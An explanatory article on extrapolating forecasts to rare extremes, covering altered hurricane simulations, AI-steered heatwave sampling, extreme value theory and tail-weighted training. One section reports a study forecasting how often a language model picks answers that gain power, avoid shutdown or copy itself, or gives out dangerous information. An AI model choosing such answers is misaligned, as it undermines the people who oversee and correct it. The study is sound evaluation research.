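Hakim and Agrawal made their Sandy-like storm with NeuralGCM, a model that solves equations of atmospheric motion and uses a neural network to correct for what they leave out. The whole calculation is differentiable, which means a computer can work out how a small change to any starting value would affect the forecast days later. The two researchers chose a target of extremely low pressure at the place where Sandy came ashore. They then minimised a penalty of roughly this form:

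$$(\text{forecast}-\text{target})^2+\alpha\times(\text{average squared change to the starting conditions})$$

A further term discouraged abrupt changes in the first hour. The computer made 1,000 rounds of small adjustments, each in the direction that lowered the penalty fastest, a procedure called gradient descent. It worked for all five hurricanes they tried:

| Hurricane | Starting pressure, original | Starting pressure, altered | Final pressure, original | Final pressure, altered |
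|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 987 hPa | 979 hPa | 976 hPa | 919 hPa |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 965 hPa | 961 hPa | 986 hPa | 922 hPa |
| Lee (2023) | 982 hPa | 981 hPa | 985 hPa | 929 hPa |
| Maria (2017) | 987 hPa | 987 hPa | 989 hPa | 930 hPa |
| Humberto (2019) | 1,000 hPa | 1,000 hPa | 984 hPa | 936 hPa |

Every altered storm was deeper than Sandy, which reached 940 hPa. Their depth depended partly on $\alpha$, which Hakim and Agrawal describe as an arbitrary choice. For Fiona, removing the limit on changes to the starting conditions gave 896 hPa, while making it ten times stricter gave 950 hPa.

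The method doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes to Fiona's starting temperatures, similar in size to the deliberate ones, none of the forecasts came close to the extreme storm. The altered forecast also relied on a trough, a southward dip in the jet stream, that was as cold as −22°C. The record for that date and hour at a weather station in Virginia is slightly warmer, at −21°C.

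A network trained on these storms would inherit NeuralGCM's errors. The version that Hakim and Agrawal used for the search has grid points about 310 km apart at the equator, too far apart to represent a hurricane's core. Fiona's actual pressure was about 930 to 935 hPa during the period they simulated, but the model started it at 987 hPa. They found that changes to the surrounding atmosphere mattered more than changes to the hurricane, and acknowledge that the coarse grid may be the reason. On a finer grid, the extreme storm was similar but weaker, at 929 hPa. NeuralGCM's neural network was also trained on ERA5, so it may be unreliable in the same unfamiliar conditions as the forecasters it would help to train.

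Hakim and Agrawal leave it to future research to train networks on data with controlled amounts of these storms. Such an experiment would test the diagnosis directly, especially if researchers added the simulated storms to a record without strong ones and then tested the network on real hurricanes.

### Steering simulations toward rare heatwaves

Researchers could estimate how often an extreme occurs by running a long climate simulation. A reliable estimate for a once-in-1,000-years heatwave would require at least 10,000 simulated years, which would take too much computing time with the best models. Rare-event sampling reduces the computing time by stopping runs that seem unlikely to produce the extreme and copying those that seem more likely to.

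Suppose a heatwave requires an unusual pressure pattern that forms in 1% of summers and leads to the heatwave 1% of the time. The heatwave's probability is then one in 10,000, and 400 ordinary runs have only a 4% chance of producing one. But about four of those runs will develop the pattern. If researchers continue each of the four as 50 slightly different copies, they can expect two heatwaves among the 200 copies. Each copy counts for 1/50 of an original run, or 1/20,000 of the total, so two heatwaves give the correct estimate of one in 10,000.

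Promising runs are difficult to recognise. Older methods copied the runs that were already hot. This works for unusually hot seasons, but today's temperature is a poor guide to a week-long heatwave next month. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) instead trained an AI emulator, a fast network, on 100 years of output from a simplified climate model called PlaSim. At regular intervals, the emulator forecast how each PlaSim run would develop, and the algorithm copied the runs that seemed likely to end in a heatwave.

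They checked the results against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs, each covering one summer. With 400 steered runs, they accurately estimated how hot seven-day heatwaves would be in France and the American Midwest for return periods (the average time between such events) of up to 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about 50 years. Estimates from the older sampling method levelled off beyond about 100 years, which falsely suggested a limit to how hot a heatwave could get.

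For a heatwave with a return period of 10,000 years, steering produced examples more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. It improved the precision of the estimated probability less consistently. For France, the gain in precision peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest heatwaves, a drop that Lancelin and colleagues attribute mainly to sampling error.

When they ran the emulator alone 50,000 times, it got both the average temperature and its variability wrong. Its estimates were inaccurate even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. A 100-year training record should contain about ten of those, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. The emulator was still useful for steering because it only had to rank the runs. PlaSim produced every heatwave, and the weights corrected for the copying, so a poor ranking would make the estimates less precise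 without biasing them.

Errors in PlaSim would not cancel in this way. If its soils dried out too slowly, for instance, it might produce too few heatwaves, and more runs would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. Lancelin and colleagues did not test how well PlaSim's rare heatwaves match real ones.

### Assuming the shape of a tail

Extreme value theory provides an assumption for estimating extremes without a simulator. The central limit theorem says that averages of many values tend toward a normal distribution under broad conditions. A similar theorem says that the excesses over a high threshold $u$ tend toward a generalised Pareto distribution:

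$$P(X>x\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ the shape. A positive $\gamma$ gives a heavy tail, and a negative $\gamma$ gives a tail with an upper limit. At $\gamma=0$ the formula becomes $e^{-(x-u)/\sigma}$. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) notes that most well-known distributions satisfy the theorem's conditions.

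If a quantity exceeds $u$ an average of $m$ times in some period, the level that it exceeds once in that period is

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left(m^{\gamma}-1\right)$$

Suppose a town gets more than 50 mm of rain on one day a year on average, and $\sigma$ is 15 mm. For the 1,000-year level, $m$ is 1,000. If $\gamma=0.2$, then $1000^{0.2}$ is about 3.98, and the level is 50 + 75 × 2.98, or about 274 mm. Other shapes give very different answers:

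| Shape $\gamma$ | 10-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 78 mm | 106 mm |
| 0 | 85 mm | 154 mm |
| 0.2 | 94 mm | 274 mm |

The three tails are hard to tell apart over a decade, but a drainage system built for 106 mm would be far too small for 274 mm. Forty years of data would contain about 40 days above the threshold. If the true shape were 0, the usual estimate would have a standard error of about 0.16, so it could easily match either of the other two rows. A lower threshold would include more days, but the approximation might not hold that far from the extremes.

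Lancelin and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on a case where they knew the answer. They fitted the distribution to 100 separate sets of 400 simulated summers. The correct heatwave temperatures fell within the range of the fits, but at return periods of around 10,000 years that range was up to four times as wide as the range from steered simulations. The assumption seems to have been sound in PlaSim's climate, but 400 summers were too few to determine the distribution's shape precisely.

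### From 1,000 prompts to 90,000

Developers of language models have a similar problem when they test a model on perhaps 1,000 prompts before releasing it to users who will send many more. The model may respond safely to all 1,000 and still misbehave after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the test by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the model responded safely to it. A flood barrier's record of 1,000 successful closings doesn't show how close each one came to failure.

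Let $p_n$ be the probability of producing the behaviour that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that for rare enough prompts, $-\ln(-\ln p_n)$ rises linearly with $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. This assumes that each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor. For example, if one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance, the factor is 4.6/6.9, or two thirds. The method then predicts a chance of about 5% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

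In one experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet an assistant for sales, medicine or other work. The model then answered multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 sets of instructions to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed probabilities. In the cases that matter most, where the model had preferred the acceptable answer throughout the small test, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

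They also forecast how likely a model was to give out dangerous information. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. However, the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

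In all of these tests, the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source. The results therefore support extrapolation to rare events produced by a known process. They don't show that the method would work if users changed their behaviour after release, and Jones and colleagues leave that question open. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does in less artificial situations.

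### Extrapolating to unseen inputs

The generalised Pareto distribution extends the range of outcomes. The engineer who measured seepage at river levels up to 5 m also needs a forecast for an input outside her data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, show that random noise can sometimes help. They compare two models of how an input $X$ and noise $\eta$ produce an outcome:

$$Y=g(X)+\eta\qquad\text{or}\qquad Y=g(X+\eta)$$

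Suppose the engineer reads the river level from a gauge upstream, and the level at the levee can be up to 1 m higher or lower. When the gauge shows 5 m, the water at the levee is sometimes close to 6 m, so her readings already contain evidence about what happens between 5 and 6 m, including any overflow. This is the model on the right. In the model on the left, the noise comes instead from the instrument that measures seepage, and the readings contain no evidence about levels above 5 m.

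Engression trains a neural network to reproduce the whole distribution of outcomes, using the same kind of penalty as FGN. Shen and Meinshausen prove that with unlimited data, engression recovers $g$ up to the largest input plus the largest noise, here 6 m. The main conditions are that the noise is added to the input before $g$ is applied, that it has the same distribution at every input, and that $g$ always rises or always falls. A network trained on squared error has no such guarantee, because it learns only the average outcome at each input.

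The guarantee holds over a smaller range of gauge readings for extreme outcomes. If the noise is spread evenly between −1 and 1 m, engression can recover the median outcome for readings up to 6 m, but the 90th percentile only up to 5.2 m, because at that reading the percentile already depends on what happens when the levee faces 6 m of water. The readings do not determine a forecast for 10 m.

Shen and Meinshausen compared methods in 590 tests on real data, each time training on one end of a variable's range and testing on the other. Engression's squared error was more than double that of the best method in 3% of the tests, compared with 25% for a neural network trained on squared error and 11% for linear regression. Linear regression often came second, possibly because many of the real relationships were nearly straight beyond the training data. In one case they analysed mathematically,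 engression also extrapolated in roughly a straight line when the noise entered after $g$. That is a sensible default for a smooth curve, but it wouldn't help predict what happens when a levee overflows.

Extreme value theory can also support extrapolation to new inputs. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, first convert inputs and outcomes to a common scale that measures how rare they are. In the upper tail, each extra unit on this scale makes a value about 2.7 times rarer. They then assume that near the edge of the data the median outcome follows

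$$\text{median}(Y^*\mid X^*=x)\approx ax+bx^{\beta},\qquad 0\le\beta<1$$

where the stars mark converted values. For large $x$ the first term dominates unless $a$ is zero, so the relationship is close to a straight line. Buriticá and Engelke show that this condition holds for a wide range of models, including many in which noise enters after $g$. Under further conditions on the tails, the relative error of the extrapolation shrinks toward zero as the record grows.

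For the levee, this relationship might hold during an overflow, since an exceptionally high river would still bring an exceptionally large flow. But the engineer has to convert the result back to cubic metres using a tail she fitted to seepage alone. The forecast would therefore miss the flood even if it correctly predicted how rare the flow would be.

### Giving the tail more weight in training

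If a record contains some extremes but they barely affect the average score, developers can change the training penalty instead of the data. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried this on three-day wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme. About 2.5% of the training cases exceeded that threshold, or roughly 2,000 examples if every station reported every day.

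They compared a simple linear method with two neural networks. The linear method and one network always output a truncated normal distribution, while the other network could produce a distribution of any shape. Wessel and his co-authors trained each with the ordinary CRPS, then added either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct penalty for poor tail calibration. With the added term multiplied by five, the results on later data were:

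| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear method | Weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Linear method | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
| Fixed-shape network | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Fixed-shape network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
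| Free-shape network | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |
| Free-shape network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |

The weighted CRPS roughly halved tail miscalibration and barely reduced average accuracy. The tail penalty was less consistent and usually worsened forecasts of ordinary winds more. The 187% increase in the linear method's overall miscalibration was from a very low level, and it was smaller in absolute terms than the improvement in the method's tail calibration.

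These results are good evidence that an average score can leave the tail of the forecast undetermined even when the data contain extremes. Wessel and colleagues trained the fixed-shape network 100 times on the same data from different random starting values. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS, but some were reasonably reliable for strong winds and others were badly miscalibrated. Adding either term greatly reduced this variation. Since the training cases did not change, missing data can't explain the part of the error that the new penalty removed.

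Reweighting can't do the same for an event that is absent from the record. If no outcome in the training data exceeds the threshold, the weighted CRPS always favours the lighter tail, so a larger weight would push the network further toward giving the event zero probability. The tail penalty would have no effect, because without any exceedances it equals 1/2 for every forecast that gives exceedances some probability.

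Developers can also weight each training case by its input's future frequency divided by its past frequency. If high river levels become ten times as frequent, each past example of them counts ten times. But as Shen and Meinshausen point out, these weights grow without limit as the past frequency approaches zero. If the river has never reached 10 m, the engineer has no example to weight.

### Declining to forecast

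A forecaster could also make no prediction when an input looks unfamiliar, or use a physics-based model instead. Buriticá and Engelke note that some studies of climate impacts exclude inputs beyond the range of their data. This would work well for the levee, because a reading of 10 m is obviously outside a record that stops at 5 m. An engineer who knew the levee's height could then make the prediction instead of the regression line.

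The atmosphere has so many variables that almost every day is unusual in some respect, and an unusual day doesn't always lead to a bad forecast. The combination of wind and humidity before Dubai's record rain had no local precedent, yet GraphCast forecast the storm well. A rule that rejected unfamiliar local conditions would have discarded that forecast. Deferring to a physics-based model also helps only if that model does better on unusual days. For record heat in 2022, ECMWF's ensemble generally did worse than the AI ensembles.

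A more serious difficulty is that a familiar input can precede an unprecedented outcome. In Hakim and Agrawal's simulations, Humberto's pressure started at 1,000 hPa with or without the alteration, but four days later it was 936 hPa with the alteration and 984 hPa without it. Hakim and Agrawal suggest that the states leading to storms like Sandy are close to those that produce ordinary storms. In Fiona's case, the trough did become unusually cold, but only about 12 hours before the storm reached its target.

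Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs could therefore miss most surprises. Suppose it flags one day in 100, and an unprecedented storm is 40 times as likely to follow a flagged day as any other. Only about 29% of such storms would follow flagged days, because unflagged days are far more common. Checking the forecast instead of the input wouldn't help, since a network that never predicts an extreme storm gives no sign that one is possible. In the storm-removal experiment, FourCastNet started from storms still within its training range and predicted that they would stay within that range.

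A weather service could run a physics-based model every day and investigate whenever its forecast was much more severe than the network's. This can work even when the starting conditions look normal, but only if the physics-based model forecasts the extreme. If the real atmosphere had matched the altered version of Fiona's starting conditions and forecasters had started from the original, all 1,000 randomly varied runs would have missed the storm.
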